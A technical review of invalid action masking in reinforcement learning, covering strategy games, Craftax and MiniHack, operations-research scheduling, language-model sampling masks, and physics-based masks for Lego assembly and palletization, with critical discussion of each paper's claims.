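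The results were clearer in the full game, where Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) found in *Gym-μRTS* that naive masking did worse than proper masking. They trained agents to command all their units on a 16×16 map against programmed opponents. They put the number of possible commands at about 50 million, although their formula gives about 116 million. Masking only the type of action helped little, but also masking its details helped considerably. Their best agent won 91 percent of its games against 13 opponents after about 60 hours of training on a single machine, though it always played on the same map and from the same corner.

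The difference between partial and full masks may explain an earlier result from StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) found that masking unavailable actions was crucial in a task about producing soldiers but made no difference in tasks about collecting minerals and fighting. Huang and colleagues point out that masks in StarCraft II cover the type of action but not its details, and expect fuller masks to help in that game too.

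### Can naive masking be right after all?

*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* defends naive masking. It proves that the proper gradient equals the naive one plus an extra term:

proper gradient − naive gradient = E[ Σ (A / I) · Σ ∇π(b | s) ]

Here A is the advantage, I is the total probability that the unmasked network gives to valid actions, and the inner sum is over invalid actions b. Naive masking therefore both improves the masked policy and changes the probabilities of invalid actions. The paper concludes that naive masking is valid and can be used without causing instability. The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because A is negative whenever an action turns out worse than expected. The second effect then reverses, and the update makes invalid actions more likely.

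The paper compares three learners on the same four maps, again with four seeds. All three choose actions with the mask. The on-policy learner uses the proper masked update, and the composite learner uses the naive one. The off-policy learner is meant to improve the unmasked policy so that it can work without a mask later.

The on-policy learner reached 40 points soonest, after 3 to 7 percent of training, but averaged about 34 points in the end, while the off-policy and composite learners came close to 40. Without the mask, the off-policy learner did best, the composite learner still earned about 30 points, and the on-policy learner earned a little on the 4×4 map and nothing elsewhere.

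These results are hard to reconcile with those of Huang and Ontañón, whose properly masked agents scored 40 on every map and still scored at least 17 without the mask. The 2023 runs were twice as long and the two programs may differ in other ways, so four seeds each are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

The off-policy learner's success also needs a different explanation from the one in the paper. The learner multiplies each update by the ratio of the unmasked to the masked probability, a standard correction called importance sampling. This correction works only if the agent sometimes tries every action that the unmasked policy might choose, but a masked agent never tries invalid ones. When an update begins, the ratio is I, so it shrinks the naive update without changing its direction.

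A more likely explanation is PPO's clipping, which ignores some updates when this ratio is too far from 1. With the common clipping setting of 0.2, if invalid actions have more than 20 percent of the probability, PPO ignores actions that turned out worse than expected and learns only from those that turned out better. On average, those updates move probability from invalid to valid actions, so the network learns to avoid the invalid ones.

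### The same mistake in language models

Naive masking has returned in the training of language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. During reinforcement learning, programs often choose only among the most likely tokens. This works as a mask, but it removes tokens that are unlikely according to the model's own probabilities, rather than impossible ones.

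*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that training becomes unstable when the tokens allowed during the update differ from those allowed when the model chose its output. To prevent this, the program stores the mask it used for choosing each token and applies the same mask during the update. This also keeps the mask constant while the parameters change, as Huang and Ontañón's argument requires.

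In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) studied what happens without the stored mask, when the program samples only likely tokens but updates as if it had sampled from all of them. They prove that adding a positive constant to every advantage then concentrates the policy on fewer tokens, and adding a negative constant spreads it out. In their tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, importance sampling left 98 percent of this drift in place. Making four updates from each batch instead of one amplified the drift sevenfold. Huang and Ontañón made ten passes over each batch, which may be why their naive agents changed so abruptly.

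Applying the mask in the update as well raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unseen maths problems by 8.8 percentage points over the naive method after ten training steps. Wang and colleagues started from a model that had already trained with the mismatch, so some of the gain may come from repairing earlier damage. The correction made no difference when the program sampled from all tokens.

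### When the mask contains an opinion

Masks for discrete actions are now common in industrial planning. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) schedule work in a simulated factory where jobs arrive at random and machines break down. The simulator determines which operations can start, and a mask removes the rest. An agent trained with a mask keeps depending on it, so they also test a method that teaches the network to avoid invalid actions by lowering their scores. They use an outright mask for outside events such as breakdowns.

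Unlike a mask based on a fact, such as a broken machine, a mask for supposedly useless actions builds the designer's opinion of good play into the agent. The μRTS mask follows the rules of the game, but Huang and colleagues still list masking as one of three sources of human knowledge in their best agent, along with the reward function and the programmed opponents.

Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, deliberately put human judgement into masks, partly so that managers would trust the results. Their first problem is a car factory's paint shop, which stores cars in lanes and releases them in an order that needs few colour changes. Some masks removed impossible moves, some enforced provably optimal moves, and one enforced a rule of thumb. With the largest storage area, an agent with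 all the masks caused about half as many colour changes as an agent with none. *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025) distinguishes the same three kinds of mask. Enforcing a rule of thumb can lower the best achievable score, unlike enforcing a provably optimal move.

The second problem is to keep a building's electricity use below a limit of 1.24 by switching off the air conditioning at most three times a day. An agent without a mask never succeeded, since an agent that switches off at random half the time uses up its three chances in about 90 minutes. Stappert and colleagues then allowed switching off only when the forecast was above a threshold. Thresholds up to 0.60 didn't help, while a threshold of 1.20 led to success in every test with perfect forecasts and in 34 percent of tests with the noisiest ones. A threshold so close to the limit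 nearly solves the problem by itself, so much of the success comes from the mask.

The third problem shows how such a mask can do harm. A shop pays 1 for each unsold item it holds in a period, and either 1 or 4 for each sale it loses because it has run out. A well-known rule recommends ordering enough to bring the stock, including orders on the way, up to a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders within 10 items of this recommendation, and another allowed only orders at least as large. The table gives the average cost per period:

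| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

Both masks saved money when lost sales were expensive, but raised costs by as much as 16 percent when lost sales were cheap. The rule is close to optimal only when running out is very costly. If a lost sale costs no more than holding an item for one period, it can be cheaper to let the shelves run empty, but the second mask forbids ordering less than the rule recommends. The paper describes training one policy for each setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, though the 16 percent increase is harder to explain that way.

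Kanervisto and colleagues had found a similar pattern in video games, where they removed buttons for the whole game instead of masking them state by state. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, agents learned faster without a button for moving backward, but in the harder scenarios of the shooter Doom, they did better with more buttons. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and, once the agent can learn, adding others back to see if performance improves.

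The mask can also be determined from data. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* uses the masked softmax with a mask based on the estimated effects of actions. The designer no longer has to judge which actions are useful, but a wrong estimate, like a designer's mistake, can remove a good action.

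## Craftax and MiniHack: training without a mask, and taking the mask away

Penalties mostly failed in μRTS, but an agent can stop choosing a useful action even without a penalty. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Renos Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents in games where an impossible action usually does nothing. Without a mask, the agents almost stopped choosing certain actions before they had spent much time in the places where those actions work. The paper calls this valid action suppression. It also studies the problem that an agent trained with a mask may be unable to play without it.

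### Two games with rare but necessary actions

Craftax is a survival game on a grid, a bit like a flat Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters, and has to eat, drink and sleep. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a world of nine floors connected by ladders. The agent earns a reward of 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time it completes each achievement in an episode. Its reward also falls by 0.1 for every point of health it loses and rises by 0.1 for every one it recovers. The maximum reward is 226 points, and the basic achievements account for only 25 of them.

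The agent can choose any of 43 actions at any time, but typically only 5 to 8 are valid. If it lacks what an action requires, nothing happens and a step goes by. One of the actions that is most rarely valid is "descend", which takes the player down a floor. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, it works only on a downward ladder, and only after the player has killed eight monsters on the current floor. An agent that never descends can't earn most of the game's points.

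They also used Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with one floor, 17 actions and 22 achievements worth 1 point each.

The other game comes from MiniHack, a toolkit for making small tasks out of the dungeon game NetHack (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021, *MiniHack the Planet*). In the task Corridor-5, the agent must get through five rooms to reach a staircase, where it earns its only point. It has 11 actions, which are eight directions, "open door", "kick" and "search". "Open door" works only next to a closed door, but the agent needs it to finish.

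Zabounidis and colleagues wrote an oracle mask for each game by copying the conditions in the game's code. Their Craftax masks also forbid stepping into lava, which is possible in Craftax-Classic but ends the episode. Forbidding this unsafe action gives the masked agents some help unrelated to suppression.

### How an agent unlearns an action before it can use it

An untrained agent gives each of the 43 actions a probability of about 1/43, or 0.023. It wanders around the top floor and sometimes tries "descend" where there is no ladder. If nothing changes, the agent is in the same state one step later, so the value of the attempt is γ·V(s), where γ is the discount factor. The advantage, the difference between this and the state's value, is

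A(s, descend) = γ·V(s) − V(s) = −(1 − γ)·V(s)

With γ = 0.99, trying "descend" reduces the agent's expected reward by 1 percent. As long as the expected total is positive, the advantage is negative and the policy-gradient update lowers the action's logit. This update is correct for states without a ladder.

The problem is that the network uses the same weights for an action in every state. It turns each state into a list of features, φ(s), and multiplies these by the action's weights to get its logit. Updating the weights for "descend" in one state therefore also changes its logit in others.

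Suppose the network has only two features. The first is 1 everywhere in the game, and the second is 1 only on a ladder. Both weights for "descend" start at 0. Each failed attempt away from a ladder lowers the first weight by, say, 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second feature is 0 there. After 50 such updates, the weights are −5 and 0. When the agent first steps on a ladder, the logit for "descend" is −5 × 1 + 0 × 1 = −5, because no update has yet changed the ladder feature's weight.

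To recover, the agent has to choose "descend" on a ladder and be rewarded for it. Entering the first dungeon earns 3 points, which would raise the second weight, but by then the agent rarely tries to descend.

With a mask, the gradient for an invalid action's logit is zero, as in μRTS. The agent never tries "descend" when it is invalid, so no failed attempts lower the weights for that action.

### The theorem

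Theorem 1 in the paper describes this for a policy whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features and start out equal. Take an action a that is valid in a state s* the agent has not visited. The theorem has two conditions:

- The action is invalid in every state the agent has visited, and worse there than the best valid action.
- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, so that an update that lowers the action's logit there also lowers it in s*.

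One update then lowers the logit in s* by

κ = η · E[ π(a | s) · |A(s, a)| · φ(s)·φ(s*) ]

where η is the learning rate and the average is over the visited states. The drop is larger if the agent tries the action often, if each attempt costs a lot, or if the visited states resemble s*. Let K be the sum of these drops over all updates so far. The theorem states that

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions. The n comes from a property of the softmax: an update raises some logits by exactly as much as it lowers others, so the changes across all n actions add up to zero. The exponentials of n numbers that add up to zero always sum to at least n. The softmax divides e^(−K) by such a sum, which gives the bound.

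With 43 actions and K = 5, as in the ladder example, the probability falls from 0.023 to at most 0.0067/43, or about 0.00016. If the other 42 logits share the increase equally, the probability is about 0.00014, so the bound is quite tight here.

The proof in the March 2026 version has a gap. It works only if the invalid action has a negative advantage, meaning that it is worse than the agent's average choice. The appendix bases this on the first condition, which only compares the action with the best valid one. Suppose the agent chooses with equal probability among an invalid action worth 0 and two valid ones worth 1 and −10. The average is −3, so the invalid action is better than average and the update makes it more likely. A similar case could arise next to a dangerous monster, where most moves make things worse. The theorem holds if we assume a negative advantage directly, and the calculation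 with γ suggests that the advantage is usually negative when the agent expects a positive total.

The bound is exponential in K, whereas the abstract of the conference version describes the probability as decaying exponentially in the number of gradient steps. K grows ever more slowly because each drop is proportional to π(a | s), the probability of trying the action in visited states, which is also falling. In the simplest case, where s* has the same features as the visited states and the advantage stays constant, K grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps, so the bound falls no faster than roughly one over the number of steps. This applies to plain gradient steps, and the experiments use PPO, which can behave differently.

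### Why an entropy bonus helps little

PPO usually comes with an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability evenly over the actions. It looks like an obvious remedy, since its upward pull on an action grows as the action's probability falls. The March version argues that this pull must eventually outweigh any advantage, so the probability can't fall below

exp( −r_max / (β·(1 − γ)) )

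where r_max is the largest reward for a single step and β is the weight of the bonus. With the bonus, then, the probability would settle somewhere between this floor and e^(−K)/n, with K now finite.

For their largest network, Zabounidis and colleagues used β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999. With a reward of 8 for the hardest achievements, the floor is e^(−4,000,000), which is far too low to matter. A larger β would raise the floor but also make the agent waste more steps on impossible actions.

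A more basic problem is that the entropy bonus acts only in states the agent visits. It can affect the policy at an unvisited ladder only through the shared weights. At the start of training, when all actions are equally likely, it has no effect. The version for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026 takes this into account and calls the bonus "reactive rather than preventive". All the unmasked agents in the experiments had an entropy bonus, and it didn't stop the suppression.

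### What happened to "descend" and "open door"

Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents for 1 billion steps in Craftax and 200 million in Corridor-5, and recorded the probability of each rare action in states where it was valid. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" on a usable ladder fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. At that rate, an agent standing on a ladder would take more than 10,000 steps on average to go down once, compared with 43 for an agent that acts at random. In Corridor-5, the probability of "open door" fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

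The probability of "descend" recovered slowly, staying below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. In a separate experiment, the unmasked network also learned to predict which actions were valid. Its probability of "descend" fell below 0.001, then jumped back above 0.1 after about 125 to 150 million steps, once the network's features distinguished ladder states from others.

Agents with the oracle mask chose the two rare actions with a probability of roughly 0.5 to 1 when those actions were valid. Part of this difference comes from the mask itself, because it leaves only 5 to 8 valid actions. Even an agent choosing randomly among them would descend 12 to 20 percent of the time, which is far above 0.0001.

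The danger of the dungeons might explain some of the drop among unmasked agents, but the masked agents faced the same monsters and kept going down. In early experiments, Matthews and colleagues found that when every achievement was worth 1 point, agents were soon killed in the dungeons and learned to stay out. They raised the rewards for harder achievements for this reason.

The paper also reports that early in training, the unmasked agents chose a valid action in fewer than 15 percent of steps, which it describes as a collapse. This figure is weaker evidence, because valid actions make up 12 to 19 percent of the list and a random agent would do about the same.

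By the end of training, the unmasked agents had mostly caught up. In Craftax, the best of them averaged 43.9 points and the masked ones 45.6, a difference of about 4 percent. In Craftax-Classic, which has no "descend" action, the same type of network did slightly better without a mask, at 19.2 points against 18.9. Suppression in these games therefore seems mainly to delay learning. The unmasked agents needed 84 percent of their training to reach a return of 1.0, and the masked ones needed 63 percent, though these figures appear to be for Corridor-5, where 1.0 is the maximum.

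A delay can still be a problem, and 1 billion steps is a large training budget. In a task where each step takes place on a real machine, an agent might never get past the first phase.

### Teaching the network which actions are possible

A mask prevents suppression, but the agent then needs access to the mask. This is easy in a simulator, which stores the exact state of the game, but a robot in a real building has no such record.

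The paper's answer is feasibility classification. The network gets one extra output for each action, which estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the oracle provides the correct answers, and the program adds the classification error to the usual PPO loss:

total loss = PPO loss + λ × classification loss

The weight λ was 10 in the main experiments. During training, the oracle mask still controls which actions the agent can take. After training, the program can build a predicted mask by allowing every action with an estimate above 0.5.

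The classifier shares its features with the policy, so it also changes what the network learns about the game. With an oracle mask alone, nothing in training requires the network to distinguish a ladder from ordinary ground. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's features in states where an action was valid and its features in states where the action was invalid. The correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1 with the mask alone and fell to about 0.4 with their best classifier.

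Most actions are invalid most of the time, so a classifier can get a high score by rejecting nearly everything. The first remedy tried was focal loss, a standard method that gives less weight to easy cases. If the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the case gets a weight of (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.25.

Focal loss takes no account of whether the agent would ever want the action. A wrong answer about an action that the agent would choose 40 percent of the time is much more harmful than one about an action it would almost never choose. Their second method, the KL-balanced loss, therefore gives each action a further weight:

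w(a) = π(a | s) · | log π_oracle(a | s) − log π_predicted(a | s) |

Here π_oracle is the policy under the true mask and π_predicted is the policy under the predicted one. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the classifier wrongly rejects two actions, one with a probability of 0.4 and the other with 0.0001, the first gets about 4,000 times as much weight as the second. A full mask would make the logarithm of a forbidden action's probability infinite, so this calculation uses a softer mask that sets invalid logits to −20.

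Without such weights, a classifier can be very accurate and still be a poor mask. The predictors with the KL-balanced loss were right about 99 percent of the time. With 43 actions per state, and if the errors were independent, that would still mean at least one mistake in about a third of states, and it matters a lot which action is misclassified.

### What it costs to do without the oracle

The table gives the average return in Craftax for a network without memory, a recurrent network, and a hybrid that combines a transformer with another kind of sequence model. Each figure is the average of four training runs.

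| Training | Mask in the test | No memory | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | None | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Oracle mask | Oracle | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Oracle mask | Oracle removed | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Oracle mask and focal loss | Predicted | 13.7 | 27.5 | 21.2 |
| Oracle mask and KL-balanced loss | Predicted | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| Oracle mask and KL-balanced loss | Oracle | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |

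The KL-balanced loss produced much better masks than focal loss. Without the oracle, the hybrid network's agent scores 43.2, which is 11 percent below the 48.8 it scores with the oracle. The paper concludes that agents can do without the oracle with minimal loss, but for the hybrid network this relies on a comparison with an agent trained without any mask, which scores 43.9, about 2 percent higher.

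So if no oracle will be available after training, the final score is no reason to choose this method over ordinary unmasked training. An experiment in the appendix supports this. It added the classifier to an agent that trained without a mask, and in tests with predicted masks, that agent did as well as one that had trained with the oracle. Training with the oracle didn't improve the predictions either. The method does offer faster progress early in training and a separate list of predicted valid actions that people can inspect and correct.

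The paper also reports that the classifier improves agents that keep the oracle, and the conference version includes this claim in its abstract. The hybrid network's score rose 7 percent with the classifier, from 45.6 to 48.8. The recurrent network scored about the same with and without it, and the network without memory scored slightly lower with it, although its results varied a lot between runs. In another experiment with the hybrid network, Zabounidis and colleagues tried five values of λ, including 10, and training returns ended at about 43 to 46 for all of them. Showing that the gain is real would take more runs.

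### Why the μRTS agents coped without their mask

The most striking figure in the table, −0.9, is the return an agent gets if it loses all its health and achieves nothing, not even picking up a piece of wood. In Crafter, the game that Craftax rebuilds, a player has at most nine health points, each worth 0.1 (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021). The agents in Corridor-5 also did badly, falling from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

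The μRTS agents of Huang and Ontañón lost much less, keeping at least 40 percent of their reward without the mask.

Huang and Ontañón switched the mask off in their test, but it isn't clear what replaced the oracle in Craftax, so the two tests may not be comparable. The main text describes the masks as removed, whereas the table of results lists the score under "predicted masks". The appendix attributes the collapse to the lack of a classifier. An agent that never trained a classifier has no meaningful predictions, so the program may have used the outputs of an untrained one. Those would lie close to the threshold of 0.5, and the resulting mask would allow and forbid actions more or less at random. An agent that can't walk or pick things up in half of all states will probably die without achieving anything, however good its policy is.

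If the Craftax agents did play with no mask, there are several other possible explanations. One is that the Craftax mask covered everything, while the μRTS mask was partial, so the μRTS agents still had to learn which directions and action types made sense.

The tasks also differ in how much wasted steps harm the agent. Without the mask, the agent wasted three quarters of its steps on the largest μRTS map, but it could still harvest during the rest because nothing attacked it. A Craftax player that wastes that many steps gets hungry, and monsters attack it.

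A third explanation is that masking leaves the logits of rare actions too high in states where those actions are impossible. The agent can only try "descend" when it is possible, and then it is often the best choice. Training therefore raises its logit, and nothing lowers it in other states. Early in training, the network with only an oracle mask gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was impossible. If the same is true of crafting, spells and other rare actions, an agent without its mask would spend nearly all its time attempting impossible actions. This would be less harmful in μRTS, where the base never moves and the worker starts next to the resources, so the map cells the agent has learned to select are usually still the right ones.

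Training time may matter too, since the Craftax agents trained for 2,000 times as many steps. In the longer μRTS runs of *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, properly masked agents earned little or no reward once the mask was removed, so it's doubtful that agents can generally do without it even in μRTS. Running the Craftax agents once with no mask and once with a random one would show how much of the collapse comes from the policy itself.

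### Where the results may not carry over

The theorem assumes fixed features, but a real network's features change as it learns. The recovery in Craftax came when the features for ladder states separated from the rest, a change the theorem leaves out. The theorem also stops applying once the agent starts visiting states where the action is valid, so it can't predict how long the recovery will take.

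All the experiments use discrete actions and symbolic observations, which list the objects around the agent instead of showing a picture. In a picture, a ladder may be only a few pixels, and its features might overlap more with those of ordinary ground. This could make suppression worse, but none of the experiments test it.

The classifier also needs a correct label for every action in every training state. Zabounidis and colleagues wrote a function by hand to produce these labels, with separate conditions for tools, spells, potions and the rest of the 43 actions. They expect noisy or incomplete labels to make the predictions worse. They think the method would be most useful for robots that train in simulation, where labels are easy to get, and then work in the real world without them. That would also test whether a classifier that is accurate in simulation stays accurate on a real robot.

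## Brick assembly: finding out which actions are physically possible

The masks for μRTS and Craftax came from the games' rules. A robot that builds with Lego bricks has no such rules to copy, because whether a brick stays in place depends on physics. *Physics-Aware Combinatorial Assembly Sequence Planning using Data-free Action Masking* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent to plan how to build a given shape, one brick at a time. At each step, the agent chooses a type of brick, a position and one of two orientations. With five types of brick and a 48 × 48 × 48 grid of positions, the agent has about 1.1 million actions to choose from. Most would leave a brick floating, overlapping another brick or sticking out of the target shape.

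### Why a brick stays up

The physics behind the mask comes from *StableLego* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024). A structure is stable if the forces on every brick add up to zero and so do the torques, the turning effects of those forces. The forces on a brick include its own weight, the push of the bricks above and the support of the bricks below. Friction between studs and sockets also holds connected bricks together, up to a limit that Liu and colleagues measured at 0.98 newtons per contact point.

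The program searches for forces that balance every brick with as little friction as possible. A brick it can't balance gets a score of 1, meaning collapse. Otherwise, the score is the largest friction force holding the brick down, divided by the friction limit. The structure is stable if every score is below 1. An earlier method required perfect balance, so it couldn't analyse designs with floating bricks and handled only about a third of the 50,000 designs in the StableLego dataset. The newer program minimises the imbalance instead, so it always returns an answer and shows which brick will fail.

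A rough calculation with their figures, ignoring sideways forces, shows why the program has to look at the whole structure. A brick eight studs long weighs 0.030 newtons. Suppose one end of it sits on a single stud at the edge of a solid wall, and the rest hangs free. The weight acts 3 stud-widths beyond the edge, while the friction acts half a stud-width behind it. The friction therefore has to be six times the weight, or 0.18 newtons, shared among the stud's four contact points. Now extend the row outwards with more bricks of the same kind, each joined to the last by one stud:

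| Bricks in the row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction per contact point at the wall (newtons) | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.26 |

A row of four bricks holds, but adding a fifth raises the friction above 0.98 newtons and the row breaks off at the wall. The agent placed the fifth brick elsewhere, so a rule that checks only that brick's own connection would miss the problem.

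### From forces to a mask

In the assembly planner, a placement is valid only if it passes five tests. The brick must lie inside the target shape, must not overlap another brick, and must be in stock. It needs free space directly above or below so that the builder can push it into place. The structure must also be stable with the new brick added. For robots, a sixth test checks that the arms have enough room and that the structure can withstand the push. The program represents the push as an extra brick weighing, for example, a kilogram, and a supporting second arm as a brick with negative weight.

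Liu and colleagues planned 280 shapes with this mask and with weaker ones, and checked whether the plans would work with real bricks. They also combined the masks with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences before each move but doesn't learn. The table gives the percentage of shapes for which each method succeeded.

| Method | Hand-made (10 shapes) | Random (150) | StableLego (100) | Hard StableLego (20) |
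|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning with penalties, no mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning, all tests except stability | 0 | 26.7 | 34 | 0 |
| Learning, simple stability rule | 30 | 92.7 | 80 | 70 |
| Learning, full mask | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tree search, full mask | 40 | 91.3 | 79 | 60 |

The simple rule accepts a structure if every brick has a connected path to the ground. The row of five bricks would pass this test but still break. Agents with the weaker masks reached the maximum reward in training, so nothing on the computer indicated that many of their finished models would collapse.

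Tree search with the full mask never chose an invalid placement, but it often ran out of valid ones, for example because it had used up the bricks it needed. The mask checks only the next step, so the learning agent had to find out which valid steps lead to a dead end.

The perfect score comes from shapes that were known to have a valid plan. The random shapes were made by choosing actions that the mask allowed, which guaranteed a plan, and the researchers checked by hand that the hard StableLego shapes had one. The mask also accepts a structure with a score of 0.99, although the friction limit is a single measured value and real bricks vary. A builder who wanted a safety margin could lower the threshold, but this would also rule out some shapes that would have held.

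### Predicting where a box will stay

Existing simulators can't reliably reproduce the grip between Lego bricks, but they can simulate a stack of boxes, so box-packing researchers can train a network to predict which placements will hold. In *Online 3D Bin Packing with Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, She and colleagues (2020) had an agent predict a mask of feasible placements and used the mask to adjust the action probabilities.

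*Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added boxes of different weight and stiffness. A heavy box can crush a soft one even if the soft one supports it fully, so rules based on the area of support no longer work. During training, simulators tried a box at every position on the pallets the agent had built, and a network learned from the results which positions to accept. When the agent chose a position that the network rejected, the program moved the box to the nearest accepted position. This makes the method a projection, although the paper calls it a mask.

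The network was about 98 percent accurate, measured as the number of positions in both the predicted and the true stable sets divided by the number in either. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Task Planners for Robotic Palletization* (2024) had reported 89.2 percent for an earlier network and 76.6 percent for a geometric rule. With the new network, the agent filled 68 percent of the space and placed all 40 boxes in 65 percent of episodes. It filled 26 percent of the space with a geometric rule and 18 percent with no mask.

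In *SHORE*, Shi and Majewicz Fey (2026) got much worse results with the same method in their own simulator. On a harder set of 60 boxes, the method filled 24 percent of the space, and 99 percent of episodes ended in a collapse. But they tested it after 1 million steps, whereas in the original experiments the network only began to converge after about 2 million.

They instead estimate the probability that a placement holds and multiply it by the expected return if it does. For example, a placement with a 95 percent chance of holding, after which the agent expects to fill another 40 percent of the bin, is worth 0.38, more than a placement that is certain to hold but leads to another 35 percent. The agent using this method filled 73.4 percent of the bin, against 71.5 percent for a comparable agent with only a geometric mask, and had slightly fewer collapses per placement. The same agent without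 stability predictions learned more slowly but eventually caught up.

### When checking costs more than learning

Computing the mask takes 60 to 70 percent of the brick planner's time. Checking the stability of all 1.1 million actions would take about 30 hours for a single step, at a tenth of a second per analysis, so the faster tests have to remove most of them first. Liu and colleagues plan to train a network to imitate their mask. *Online 3D Bin Packing with Fast Stability Validation and Stable Rearrangement Planning* (2025) describes a faster stability check for boxes.

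Reboul and colleagues give the example of building design, where even a fast planner might never finish its mask. They ask how an agent can learn the mask from its own attempts while losing as little reward as possible. An agent that takes an invalid action enters the cemetery state and loses all the reward it could still have earned in that episode.

In the model, the agent knows d features, φ(s, a), for every action in every state, but it doesn't know their d weights, u. Each attempt reveals the action's exact score, φ(s, a)·u, which is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. A positive score means the action is valid.

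The agent keeps track of all the weights that fit the scores it has seen. It certifies an action as valid if all of these weights give the action a positive score, and as invalid if they all give it a negative one. Otherwise, the action is uncertain.

### Two attempts that settle the rest

Suppose a placement has two features, the number of studs that connect and the number that hang free. The true weights are 0.4 and −0.3, but the agent only knows that the squares of the two weights add up to at most 1. It first tries a brick with one connected and one free stud, written (1, 1), and sees a score of 0.1. It then tries (1, 2) and sees −0.2. The second brick fell, and the difference between the scores shows that each free stud costs 0.3. A connected stud must therefore add 0.4, and the agent can now calculate every other score:

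| Placement | Possible scores after one attempt | Score after two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.2, certified valid | 0.2, certified valid |
| (2, 1) | −0.56 to 0.86, uncertain | 0.5, certified valid |
| (2, 3) | −0.46 to 0.96, uncertain | −0.1, certified invalid |
| (8, 7) | 0.04 to 1.46, certified valid | 1.1, certified valid |

The agent could have learned this without dropping a brick. After the first attempt, it could have tried (8, 7), which was already certified valid. The resulting score of 1.1, together with the first score of 0.1, also determines both weights. An agent can therefore learn which actions are invalid by trying only valid ones, provided that their scores give it new information.

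With d features, an agent that never repeats a certified mistake can make at most d mistakes. Each mistake gives the agent an equation for the weights that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and d such equations determine all the weights.

### The price of not knowing the mask

Reboul and colleagues measure the cost of learning as regret, the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. They prove that for some problems, the expected regret of any algorithm over T episodes of H steps is at least

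(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

The proof uses a starting state with d − 1 actions, only one of which is valid. An agent that picks an invalid action loses the episode's entire reward of H, and the failure doesn't reveal which of the other actions is valid. With 21 features and 10-step episodes, an agent's expected loss after 20 episodes is at least 50 points. The theorem is stated for two or more features, but the proof in the appendix needs at least three.

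An algorithm called version-space optimism comes within a constant factor of this bound. Before each episode, it picks the best plan allowed by any mask that fits the scores so far. If the plan contains only valid actions, the agent loses nothing, because no plan under the true mask could be better. If the plan includes an invalid action, the agent loses at most H but learns something new about the weights. This can happen at most d times, so the regret is at most H · min(T, d).

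These results assume that the agent already knows the rewards and how actions change the state. For an agent that has to learn these too, a further theorem gives conditions under which the effort of learning the mask is simply added to the ordinary effort of learning.

### When optimism wastes attempts

The optimistic algorithm can still be a poor choice for a particular problem. In a simplified version of the paper's example, an episode lasts 100 steps and starts in a room with 40 untested doors. One door opens onto a room worth 100 points, and the others are invalid. A safe corridor is worth 98 points, and at its end the agent can use the last step to test any one of the same doors, earning 1 more point if it is the right one.

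The optimistic agent assumes that every untested door might be worth 100 points, while the corridor is worth at most 99, so it never takes the corridor. On average it tries 19.5 wrong doors and loses 100 points on each, or 1,950 in total. An agent that tests doors at the end of the corridor loses only 2 points on each wrong door, or about 40 in total.

The alternative algorithm, λ-planning, finds such routes by putting a price on information. It plans as if the episode ended at the first uncertain action and paid a bonus λ there. It then looks for the smallest bonus that makes this plan worth as much as the optimist's best hope. For a given route, the bonus has to be

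λ = (optimistic value − reward collected on the way) / probability of reaching an uncertain action

Testing a door at the start requires a bonus of (100 − 0)/1 = 100, and testing one at the end of the corridor requires (100 − 98)/1 = 2. The algorithm chooses the route that requires the smaller bonus. Its expected regret is at most the sum of these bonuses, each multiplied by the number of unknown directions in the weights that the episode resolves.

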